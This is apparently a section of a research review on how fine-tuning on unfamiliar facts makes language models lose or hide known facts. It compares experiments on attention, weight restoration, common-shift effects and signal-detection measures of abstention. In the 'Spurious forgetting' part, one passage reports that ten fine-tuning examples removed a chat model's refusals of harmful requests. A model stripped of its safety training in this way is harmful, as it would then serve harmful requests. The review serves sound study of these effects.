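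In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on eight groups of people, one after another, and saved copies along the way. They then trained new models from scratch, using the attention patterns from a saved copy in place of the models' own. Patterns from later copies generally helped the new models learn better, so the original model's attention had kept improving for the task as a whole, even as the model moved on to other people and forgot much about the earlier ones. But the copies were 2,000 steps apart, so a disturbance that lasted only a few hundred steps after each switch would not have shown up.

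They also reproduced the collapse in a network with no attention layers. It had a single hidden layer of 256 units and learned to match 8,192 random vectors, which stood in for names, to 30 possible answers. When they trained it on new pairs, its performance on the old pairs dropped quickly, and it learned the new ones more slowly. Replaying old pairs helped only partly, as in the transformer.

This shows that damaged associations are enough to produce the collapse, but not that they produced it in the transformer. The small network was also much more crowded than the transformer. Its 8,192 answers take about 40,000 bits to store, and it had at most about 33,000 weights, so it had to store at least 1.2 bits per weight. By the same calculation, the facts about all 64,000 people take up less than 0.1 bits per weight in the transformer. New facts probably disturb old ones more easily in the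 small network.

### Training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers

Kaplan and colleagues intervened more directly. They froze some of the weights in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and trained the rest on the same 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Each feed-forward layer has two input matrices and one output matrix, which they also trained separately.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
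|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward output matrices | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model, while training only the attention layers did almost none. This suggests that the damage is in the feed-forward layers but does not prove it.

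But the model with trainable attention learned only about 80 of the 8,000 unknown facts. If learning new facts causes the damage, this model should have suffered little, regardless of where the damage normally occurs. The three feed-forward runs lost 1.3, 4.8 and 14.9 points on held-out facts compared with this model, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts they learned. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the amount of new factual content, not on which weights store it.

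Attention patterns can also change while the attention weights are frozen, because an attention layer computes its pattern from the vectors it receives, and these change when earlier feed-forward layers change. Suppose the frozen weights give the name a value of 1 and the rest of the question a value of 0. The name then gets 73% of the attention under the one-layer model's formula. If training changes the vector at the name so that the same weights give it a value of 0, its share falls to 50%. The run with frozen attention weights could therefore have lost its answers because attention shifted.

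The run that trained only attention is a better test of the disposition account. This model could memorise hardly any unknown facts, so its best way to reduce the loss on them was to make a general guess. Training could also change the weights that direct attention. If training on unknown facts easily teaches a model to ignore the subject, this model should have learned to do so. Yet it answered 93.1% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 95.8% for a model trained only on known facts.

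The known facts in the training data may have kept the model's attention on the names, since Dang and colleagues found that known facts of the same type protect accuracy. Training only the attention layers, and only on unknown facts, would be a stricter test.

The result may not carry over to larger models either. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and that training only one of the four attention matrices was the only way to preserve held-out facts. Two of these matrices determine where the model attends, but the other two transform the information that attention moves, so they can store associations. Damage to an attention layer therefore doesn't always change where the model attends.

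### Restoring the original weights

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* instead undid changes after training. The researchers ranked the weights of fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models by how much each had changed relative to its original value, then reset the most changed ones. The table shows accuracy on questions from the same topics as the training data, averaged over five levels of prior knowledge, for models trained on 1,920 examples.

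| Share of weights restored | Trained on least-mastered facts | Trained on facts of middle mastery | Trained on best-mastered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Restoring 40% of the weights raised the accuracy of the model trained on the least-mastered facts by 10.5 points. That brought it to about the 55.3% that a model trained on only 240 such facts scored without restoration. The other two models gained less than 4 points at best. Training on the least-mastered facts therefore caused more of the harm that restoration can reverse.

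The restored model also kept most of what it had learned. Resetting 20% of its weights lowered its accuracy on its training facts only from 16.6% to 15.2%, so the changes that damaged other answers were mostly not the ones that stored the new facts. However, this model had trained for one epoch and learned few new facts, so the result may not hold for a model that has memorised thousands of them.

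About 80% of the changes that the researchers call redundant were in the feed-forward layers, which contain about 81% of this model's combined attention and feed-forward weights. The redundant changes were therefore spread almost exactly as one would expect if location made no difference, so the 80% figure is little evidence that the damage is to stored associations.

The two attention matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to contained 7.5% of these changes and about 10% of the weights, so the changes were not concentrated there either. To locate the damage, one would have to restore only these two matrices in one run and only the feed-forward layers in another, then compare the gains.

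The researchers restored the model four layers at a time, apparently after training on 240 examples. For the least-mastered facts, restoring any block within layers 9 to 28 of the 32 changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Restoring the first four layers reduced accuracy to 9.8%, presumably because the later layers had adapted to the changes there. These models had lost little, so the test is weaker evidence about severe damage.

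### Why the attention measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different baselines. Zucchet and colleagues compared the model with itself before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on known facts. Such training raises attention to names. In Dang and colleagues' penalty experiment, a model whose attention outputs hardly changed had 9.21% less attention to names than the normal baseline, which suggests the size of that increase.

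A model trained on unknown facts could therefore show a drop of about 9% because its attention had not improved. Ghosal and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned models with each other. Measuring attention before fine-tuning as well would show whether unknown facts reduce attention or only keep it from rising.

The tasks also differed. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the model saw the same kinds of sentence before and during fine-tuning, so it had already learned where to attend to find a person's name. Dang and colleagues' model was learning to answer questions for the first time, and unknown facts may do more harm while a model is still learning where to attend. Fine-tuning a model first on questions about known facts and then on questions about unknown ones would test this explanation. If it is right, attention should stay much more stable in the second stage.

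The models also had different histories, since Zucchet and colleagues' much smaller one had never learned from ordinary text.

Finally, attention could fall because the stored information has already changed. Kaplan and colleagues found drift in held-out subjects' representations at layer 14, which is within the range of layers where Dang and colleagues measured attention in the same model. An attention layer uses the vector at a name to compute how much weight to give that name, so a drifted vector may receive less attention.

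The loss of attention to the name cannot cause the drift in the name's vector while the model processes a question. These models pass information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the name doesn't depend on how much attention later positions give it. Training could still cause the drift and the loss of attention separately.

Models usually attend less to subjects they know little about, so a model that has lost some of its information about a person might attend less to that person's name for that reason alone.

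### Putting intact attention into the damaged model

Swapping attention patterns between models could show whether changes in attention cause the hallucinations or are only a symptom of damage elsewhere. The test requires two versions of the same model, one damaged by training on unknown facts and the other fine-tuned only on known facts, so that both answer in the same format. The experimenter records the intact version's attention patterns on a held-out question, then runs the damaged version on the same question with those patterns in place of its own.

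If putting the intact model's attention patterns into the damaged model brings back the correct answers, the stored associations must have survived. If it doesn't, the damage is in the information that attention carries. Putting the damaged patterns into the intact model is a check, because it should produce the errors only if attention causes them. If each swap has only part of its predicted effect, both kinds of damage are probably present.

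*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows that such a swap can work between two training stages of one model. Replacing all attention patterns in a band of middle layers transferred 61–73% of the difference between the stages in how the model responded to biasing cues in a prompt. Replacing the patterns in randomly chosen sets of six layers elsewhere always transferred less than 30%, and giving a model its own recorded patterns reproduced its original output almost exactly. An experiment on lost facts would need the same controls, because foreign attention patterns could themselves cause errors.

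An experiment can also swap weights instead of patterns. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes this design for a one-layer transformer trained on one set of sequences and then on another. The hybrid model combines the attention weights from after the switch to the second set with the feed-forward weights from before it. If the feed-forward layer stores the sequences, the hybrid should recall the first set again.

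This test is harder to interpret in a model with many layers, because restoring the feed-forward weights also changes the inputs from which later layers compute their attention. A recovery could therefore come from the restored weights themselves or from the changed attention. Swapping the attention patterns, by contrast, leaves the damaged weights in place and changes only which tokens the model attends to. None of the studies that measured attention or froze and restored weights ran this test on a model that had lost known answers.

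## Whether the lost facts are erased or only hidden

Swapping attention patterns is one way to test whether a model still stores a fact after it stops giving the right answer. Several groups have run simpler tests.

A lost fact is *hidden* if the model can recover it without being trained on that fact again, and *erased* if it can't. Each test for this can mislead.

| What brings the answer back | Why it may not prove that the fact was stored |
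|---|---|
| A new prompt | The model may infer the answer from other facts |
| A choice among options | With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time |
| A small edit to the weights | Choosing the edit by its effect on old facts could add information about them |
| Training on other old facts | The model may learn regularities that help it guess |
| Only training on the fact itself | The fact counts as erased, though unusually fast relearning would suggest a trace |

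A suitable prompt should bring a lost fact back under the strong reading of the disposition account, but not under the capacity account. Either result is possible under the interference account, because a small change in the scores can push the correct answer into second place, where a prompt could still recover it, while a large change can destroy the association.

### Solved examples in the prompt

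Gong and colleagues tried new prompts on their versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on known or unknown facts. After training had converged, they gave the models each test question either by itself or after a few solved examples, most of which included written-out reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test questions | Unknown facts, question alone | Known facts, question alone | Unknown facts, with examples | Known facts, with examples |
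|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 24.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 42.2 |
| PopQA | 27.0 | 35.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| MMLU | 33.9 | 37.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |

The examples cut the disadvantage of training on unknown facts from 13.7 points to about 3 on EntityQuestions, and from 8.6 points to less than 1 on PopQA. This suggests that most of the missing answers were still in the weights. Rewording the questions without adding examples lowered accuracy and left the disadvantage large, so the examples and the reasoning were what reduced it.

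The result is weaker than it looks. Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, which slightly favors that model. They also compared overall accuracy without checking whether the model had regained the specific answers it lost. On MMLU, the examples widened the gap from 3 points to 13.

### Right answers in the wrong form

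In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how many points a model can lose just because the scoring rejects the form of its answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four-option medical exam questions, with target answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. They did not choose the questions for containing facts the model did not know, so the experiment is about fine-tuning in general.

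After this training, the model's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions from MMLU rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%. These two tests cover different facts, so the researchers also tested one set of TriviaQA facts in both formats. Exact-match accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed. The model also usually still ranked the first token of the correct answer highest, almost as often as before the training.

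Chen and colleagues then read 300 wrong answers from the fine-tuned model to questions the base model had answered correctly. Of these, 232 (77.3%) were too long or in the wrong format, such as a correct name followed by an explanation. When they put four solved examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 270 of the 300 questions (90%) correctly. Even if the examples fixed all 232 format failures, they must also have fixed at least 38 of the other 68 answers, which included wrong names, refusals and correct answers that exact matching had rejected.

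If the 300 answers are typical, only about 5 of the 21 points the model lost on TriviaQA could reflect missing knowledge, and the prompt recovered some of those too. Qwen 2.5 3B lost more, with its exact-match accuracy falling from 30.6% to 1.0%. Training on medical questions is unlikely to have erased nearly everything this model knew about trivia.

Exact matching is therefore a reliable measure of forgetting only if the fine-tuned model still gives short answers. The original experiment meets this condition because its training and test questions had the same format. Models trained on known facts in that format still correctly answered nearly all the questions they had known best, so the format cannot explain why unknown facts did so much more harm. Experiments that train on mathematics or code and then test trivia need a second measure, such as a grader that accepts longer answers or a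 multiple-choice test of the same facts.

### Stored facts that models do not produce

A gap between what a model stores and what it produces also exists without deliberate training on new facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Inside-Out* by comparing two ways of ranking possible answers to a question. One uses only the model's output probabilities, and the other uses a linear classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. Under either method, the model's knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranks higher.

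Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the internal measure showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best output measure. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model can therefore store a fact that repeated sampling does not reveal.

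Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models store many facts they cannot recall, and that reasoning can bring some of them back. When models trained to reason at length wrote out their reasoning, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall. They got right only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of inference, so the reasoning probably helped the models find the stored facts.

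Models could also pick out correct answers that they could not produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74.0% when the question reversed subject and answer. The reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form.

Neither study tested models before and after training on new facts, so they show only that hidden facts are common. Calderon and colleagues suggest that new knowledge in later training stages may be one reason facts become hidden.

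### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether lost facts are only hidden. They used the term *spurious forgetting* for a loss of performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. They began with a safety experiment in which training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%, which suggested that the first ten examples had not erased what the model had learned from extensive safety training.

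In one experiment, a model pre-trained on facts about 100,000 invented people learned to answer questions about them. It was then trained on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training. They retrained each copy for one epoch on facts about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Learning some people's birthdays cannot teach a model the birthdays of others, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps recovered to almost 100%, and the final copy reached 96%. By this test, training on 20,000 unfamiliar people had erased only about 4% of the old knowledge.

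Zheng and colleagues attribute the rest to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task. They found that the first 150 steps mostly undid the weight changes from learning to answer questions about the old people. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old people from 11% to 44%. Keeping a fifth of the old data in the training set raised it to 77%.

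This explanation does not identify exactly what the model had lost. Both sets of questions covered the same six attributes, so the model had not simply lost the question format.

### A collapse that reverses without replay

Palit and colleagues found a more specific mechanism by building a case where the model recovers old facts without seeing any of them again. They pre-trained small transformers on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each of six attributes, such as birthplace or employer, they split the possible answers in half, and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

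Recall of group B barely changed at first. Recall of group A went through three phases, shown here for the transformer with feed-forward layers:

1. In the *collapse*, recall fell to 53% within 30 steps, when the model had learned only a minority of the new facts.
2. In the *recovery*, recall rose to 93% as the model learned the rest of the new facts.
3. In the *erosion*, recall fell slowly to about 75%.

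A second transformer, with only attention layers, followed the same course but fell to 12%. When the new people's answers came from both halves, neither model collapsed suddenly. The model with feed-forward layers still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

No old fact appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the information that made the recovery possible must have survived in the weights. At the lowest point, the attention-only model recalled 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% of the group's facts it still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half. It would therefore have answered most questions correctly on a multiple-choice test whose options all came from that half.

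### How overlapping keys hide old facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in an associative memory with two layers. As in the simpler memory behind the interference account, each fact links a key to an answer. Each key again combines a part common to all facts, *μ*, with a random part of its own, *e*ᵢ:

*k*ᵢ = √*α* · *μ* + √(1 − *α*) · *e*ᵢ.

Any two keys therefore overlap by about *α*, which sets the size of the part they share. The first layer turns a key into an internal state *h*. A normalisation step then rescales *h* to a fixed length, as in transformers, and the second layer computes a score for each answer.

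Training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact in the same direction:

rate of change of *h* ≈ −*α* · *δ̄*.

Here *δ̄* is the average error of the new facts, where a fact's error is the gradient of its loss with respect to its internal state. Averaging mostly cancels the differences between individual errors. If all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, the errors share a push towards that half, so all old facts receive this push. This movement of the old facts is the *common shift*.

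The normalisation makes the shift more harmful. Suppose an old fact's state has length 3 and consists only of its own part. Normalisation scales that part to length 1. If training adds a shift of length 4 at right angles to it, the state's length becomes 5, and normalisation scales the fact's own part to 3/5 = 0.6 and the shift to 4/5 = 0.8. Suppose also that the own part supports the correct answer with strength 5 and a rival from the same half with strength 2, and that the shift supports a new answer with strength 5.

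| State of the old fact | Own part | Shift | Correct answer | Rival from the same half | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| After the common shift | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |

The model now gives the new answer, but the correct one still beats its old rival. The fact is hidden.

Normalisation also causes the recovery. Early in training, the part specific to each new fact points to a wrong answer, so a shift that shrinks this part lowers the loss. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, these parts point to the right answers and shrinking them raises the loss, so training reduces the shift. The shift also decreases for the old facts, because their keys contain the same shared part.

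Palit and colleagues describe this with an equation for the length of the common shift, *s*:

rate of change of *s* = *α*√*d* · *σ*(*σγ*ₛ − *sγ*ᵢ) / (*s*² + *σ*²)^(3/2).

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and *σ* is the length of a new fact's own part. The shared margin *γ*ₛ measures how much the shift's direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin *γ*ᵢ measures the same for the new facts' own parts. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. With *σ* = 1 and made-up margins, it changes as follows:

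| Stage | *s* | *γ*ₛ | *γ*ᵢ | Bracket | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of fine-tuning | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Grows |
| New answers in the right half but still wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Grows |
| New facts mostly learned | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | Shrinks |

The equation assumes that all the new facts have the same *s* and *σ*. A version without this assumption predicted the shift in the simulation to within 1% of its range.

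All three ingredients are necessary. In the simulation, reducing the overlap between the keys slowed the collapse, and spreading the new answers over the whole vocabulary caused only gradual forgetting. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The recovery is incomplete even with normalisation, because the force that reverses the shift weakens as the model's errors on the new facts disappear. Chance similarities between the keys' own parts also give the old facts small pushes, which differ from fact to fact. Nothing reverses these pushes, and they cause the erosion by accumulating for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts.

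### Removing the shift from trained models

Palit and colleagues tested whether the common shift causes the collapse. For each attribute, they averaged the change in answer scores across all of group A's facts and subtracted that average from each old fact's scores. The table shows the results at the lowest point of the collapse.

| Model | Recall of group A | Correct answer first within A's half | Recall after removing the shift |
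|---|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 17% | 93% | 100% |
| Transformer, attention layers only | 12% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| Transformer with feed-forward layers | 53% | 97% | 99% |

Subtracting an average cannot supply the answer to any particular question, so the individual facts must still have been in the model. Later in training, the same subtraction restored fewer facts because the erosion had changed each one differently.

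In the transformer with feed-forward layers, restoring the original feed-forward weights removed 46% of the shift. Restoring the original attention weights removed 47% for those that determine what information moves, but only 3% for those that determine where the model attends. In these models, old facts can therefore become hidden without the model learning to ignore the subject's name.

OLMo 2 1B is a harder test because it was pre-trained on ordinary text, so nobody controls how much its keys overlap. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real products whose manufacturers it could not name. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

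Recall first rose to about 93%, because training on documents full of facts taught the model to continue with an answer instead of other text. Recall then fell in both cases. Since these old facts come from many kinds of prompt, the researchers could not average over their scores. They instead removed the largest component (the top singular direction) of the change to each weight matrix. This component held only about 15% of the squared norm of a typical change.

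| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts after the edit | New facts | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The successful edit also removed some of the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. With real products, when the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones. At the point in training when the unedited model knew as many new facts, it recalled only 73% of the old ones. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, restoring the weights that had changed most also brought back about 10 points of accuracy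 without any training on the lost facts.

Recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on the invented people, as it did in the small transformers, but never during training on the real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car's name points to a carmaker. The common shift would then keep helping with the new facts, so training would not undo it. This explanation is still tentative because the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, and the results come from only one model.

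### A general bias that comes from overlap

No competing account fully describes the common shift. It behaves like a disposition, since it changes the answers to many old questions at once and leaves the stored facts mostly intact. At the lowest point in the associative memory, 82% of the model's answers about group A came from the wrong half, and they were skewed toward the answers most common among the new facts. This is close to Kang and colleagues' default guess. But the bias affects the old facts because their keys overlap with the new ones, not because the model has learned a rule about when to use its knowledge. The bias disappears when the keys have no shared part.

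The erosion is interference from the new facts. When the associative memory got one of group A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

How much of each kind of loss a model suffers depends on the data, as the data-dependence account holds, but the properties that matter are where the new answers lie and whether the subjects' names help predict them. The capacity account cannot explain the collapse, because the old facts came back while the model was storing more new ones.

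The two processes also respond differently to replay. When Palit and colleagues repeated 16 of the 128 old facts throughout the associative memory's training, the lowest recall of the other old facts rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. Replaying a few old facts can counteract a shift that all facts share, but it can do little about damage specific to other facts. Counteracting the shared shift may also be how known facts at the end of training helped in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

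The founding experiment meets one of the conditions for a common shift, because none of the answers to its test questions appeared in the training data. Its subjects were also real, so their names could hint at the answers, as with the products. A shift that training never reversed could therefore explain some of the lost answers, and Gong and colleagues' success with new prompts on the same kind of question is consistent with this. The timing fits less well, because most of the loss came late in training, while the shift starts before the model has learned the new facts.

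In Kaplan and colleagues' test with invented towns, by contrast, the common pushes should have largely cancelled out. If they did, most of the 39 points the model lost were due to erosion, and removing a common shift would not restore them. Nobody has tried to recover those answers with a new prompt or an edit to the weights.

Zheng and colleagues' result is harder to explain. They drew the old and new people from a single dataset, so the new answers presumably covered the same range as the old ones. Palit and colleagues' models forgot slowly under those conditions, but the performance of Zheng and colleagues' model on the old facts collapsed within 150 steps, even though the model still stored almost all of them. New facts must therefore be able to hide old ones in at least one other way.

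## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Most of the completed experiments changed several things at once, so more than one explanation fits their results. The table lists what each explanation predicts when one thing changes and the rest stays constant. The disposition column uses the strong reading, in which the model bypasses facts it has stored. A ✓ means that the result of a completed experiment matches the prediction, a ✗ means that it does not, and a ? means that the result has another plausible explanation.

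| What changes | Disposition | Interference | Data-dependence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of new names to known ones | No effect, if the habit is general ✗ | More damage with more similarity ✓ | No effect at equal knowledge ✗ | Almost no effect ✗ |
| Number of new facts | Damage soon levels off ? | Damage grows, mainly for similar names ✓ | Share of new facts matters more than their number ? | Damage grows for any kind of name ✗ |
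| Label: "I don't know" instead of an answer | No damage ✓ | Little damage ✓ | Depends on the known facts in the mix | No damage ✓ |
| Popularity at equal knowledge | No effect | Effect only through overlap | No effect, if popularity only reflects knowledge | No effect |
| Order of the same examples | Least damage with known facts last ? | Little effect ? | Least damage with known facts last ? | No effect ? |
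| Freedom to abstain | Fewer refusals ✓ | Refusals stay the same ✗ | Refusals stop matching what the model knows ✓ | Refusals stay the same ✗ |

The marks in the first two rows come from Kaplan and colleagues, whose model lost 39 points after learning a million name-like places and at most 4 after learning identifiers. The two question marks are there because the share of new facts presumably grew along with their number. Interference that builds up fact by fact is also not the only effect that grows with the number of new facts. When Palit and colleagues gave OLMo 2 1B four times as many invented people to learn, the temporary collapse of old facts became deeper and longer.

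Gekhman and colleagues ran the label experiment, and accuracy on answered questions stopped falling. Three explanations predict this result, so it doesn't show which of them is right. Dang and colleagues found less damage when known facts came last in training than when the data was shuffled, but they didn't control for how well the model had learned the new facts. The last row is based on work by Becker and colleagues, whose models almost stopped refusing to write biographies after training on unknown claims. Ghosal and colleagues varied how popular the facts were, but didn't control for the model's knowledge of them.

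### Separating willingness from knowledge

A model that may say "I don't know" has to settle both whether to answer and what to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, describes the choice to answer with two numbers. Let *H* be the share of known questions that the model answers and *F* the share of unknown questions that it answers. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

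*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Discrimination, *d′*, is high when the model answers what it knows and declines the rest. The criterion, *c*, is positive for a model that tends to decline and negative for one that tends to answer.

Suppose a model answers 80% of known and 20% of unknown questions before fine-tuning. The table compares two possible results of the training.

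| | Known questions answered | Unknown questions answered | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After: only willingness has changed | 95% | 48% | 1.70 | −0.80 |
| After: discrimination has halved | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

The two fine-tuned models make up answers to 48% and 50% of unknown questions. Counting made-up answers would make them look about equally damaged, although only one has become worse at distinguishing known questions from unknown ones.

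Neither number measures whether the model answers known questions correctly, so the experiment also needs a test in which the model has to answer. Two training sets could share the same known facts and the same few hundred refusals. One set would add unknown facts with their answers, and the other would add more known facts. The experimenter would then ask both models held-out known questions and new unknown ones, first allowing "I don't know" and then requiring an answer.

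| Account | Criterion *c* | Discrimination *d′* | Accuracy on known facts when the model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition, weak reading | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Disposition, strong reading | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Interference | Unchanged | Falls if the model declines questions whose answers it has lost | Falls most for subjects similar to the new ones |
| Data-dependence | Falls | Falls most for types of fact without known examples | Falls most for the same types |
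| Capacity | Unchanged | Same as for interference | Falls evenly |

Requiring an answer removes a confound in Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment, where a refusal could hide a lost fact. Lost facts can also lower *d′*, because a model that forgets a fact and then declines the question scores worse even if it can still tell what it knows. To check for this, the experimenter could repeat the SliCK test after fine-tuning and sort the questions by what the model knows now. If the model can still tell what it knows, *d′* should recover.

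Becker and colleagues published enough data for a partial version of this analysis. They tested their models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and reported what share of the unanswerable ones each model refused and what share of its refusals were justified. The values below, calculated from those two shares, are for the model trained on the original human answers and the Recall Rewrite model, whose training data left out unknown claims and included 302 refusals.

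| What makes questions unanswerable | Training data | Answerable answered | Unanswerable answered | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | Original | 88% | 56% | 1.04 | −0.67 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 73% | 34% | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| A noun replaced by an invented one | Original | 76% | 49% | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 53% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| A false premise | Original | 88% | 43% | 1.37 | −0.52 |
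| | Recall Rewrite | 77% | 36% | 1.12 | −0.20 |

The Recall Rewrite model was more reluctant to answer in all three tests. Its discrimination was the same in one, somewhat higher in another and somewhat lower in the third. So the new training data mainly changed how willing the model was to answer, as the weak reading predicts. But the added refusals could have caused this even if the unknown claims had stayed in the data.

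On two of the three tests, training on unknown claims made the models less selective about what they refused, even though every training set contained the same refusals. But questions about things that do not exist are only a stand-in for questions about real facts that a model never learned.

### Pitfalls in measuring willingness

Both training sets should contain refusals, because models fine-tuned without them answer nearly everything. If both answer rates are 100%, *z* is infinite and *d′* is undefined. The usual correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies to refusals of harmful requests, adds 0.5 to the count of answers and 1 to the number of questions. With 100 questions of each kind, all answered, both rates become 100.5/101, or 99.5%, and *d′* is zero. This looks like a total loss of discrimination, but the model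 may never have learned that it could decline.

The formulas also assume that the model's evidence varies equally for known and unknown questions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption on 168,000 answers that three models gave to factual questions. It used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and this probability varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions.

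This can make a change in willingness alone look like a loss of discrimination. Suppose the spread for unknown questions is 0.6 times the spread for known ones, and the model again starts by answering 80% of known questions and 20% of unknown ones. If it becomes willing enough to answer 48% of the unknown questions, it will answer 91% of the known ones, instead of the 95% that equal spreads would give. The formula then gives a *d′* of 1.37 instead of 1.68, although the evidence has not changed.

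One remedy is to measure *H* and *F* at several levels of willingness to answer, for example by telling the model that the penalty for wrong answers is larger or smaller, and to compare the resulting curves. Another is to find the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does. Sampling at different temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks tokens) is a poor substitute, because Cacioli found that it changed both the criterion and the measured sensitivity. In one model, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as temperature rose, even though its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A high *d′* therefore does not prove that the model still has its facts.

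A model may also be biased toward certain words. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reworded the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased toward the word "no". An experiment on unknown facts could check for this bias by asking both "Can you answer this question?" and "Should you decline this question?"

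Fine-tuning can change a model's willingness to act without significantly changing its discrimination. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations had been shifted towards acting. This moved the criterion but did not significantly change discrimination, whereas training on the correct labels changed both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar pattern between two generations of DeepSeek's models, where *d′* rose from 1.27 to 1.32 and the criterion moved by 0.27 towards acting. Both studies concern actions, not factual recall, but they show that training can produce the kind of change the weak reading describes.

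### Practising answers without memorising them

Replacing answers a model doesn't know with "I don't know" in its training data stops it from both practising unsupported answers and memorising new facts. Adding another kind of label could separate these two effects.

The experiment would use Kaplan and colleagues' two kinds of invented place, name-like ones such as Bergadena and identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Each kind would get three kinds of label in separate runs:

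- *A fixed country.* The model has to answer and can memorise which country belongs to which place.
- *The country frequencies.* The target is a probability for every country, the same for all invented places. The model learns to name a country but has nothing to memorise about any one place.
- *"I don't know".* The model neither names a country nor memorises one.

Drawing a new random country each time a place appears would also prevent memorising. But the model would keep getting the draws wrong, so training would keep changing its weights, and those changes alone could damage the model's knowledge of old facts. If the target is the frequencies instead, the error falls to zero once the model has learned to guess.

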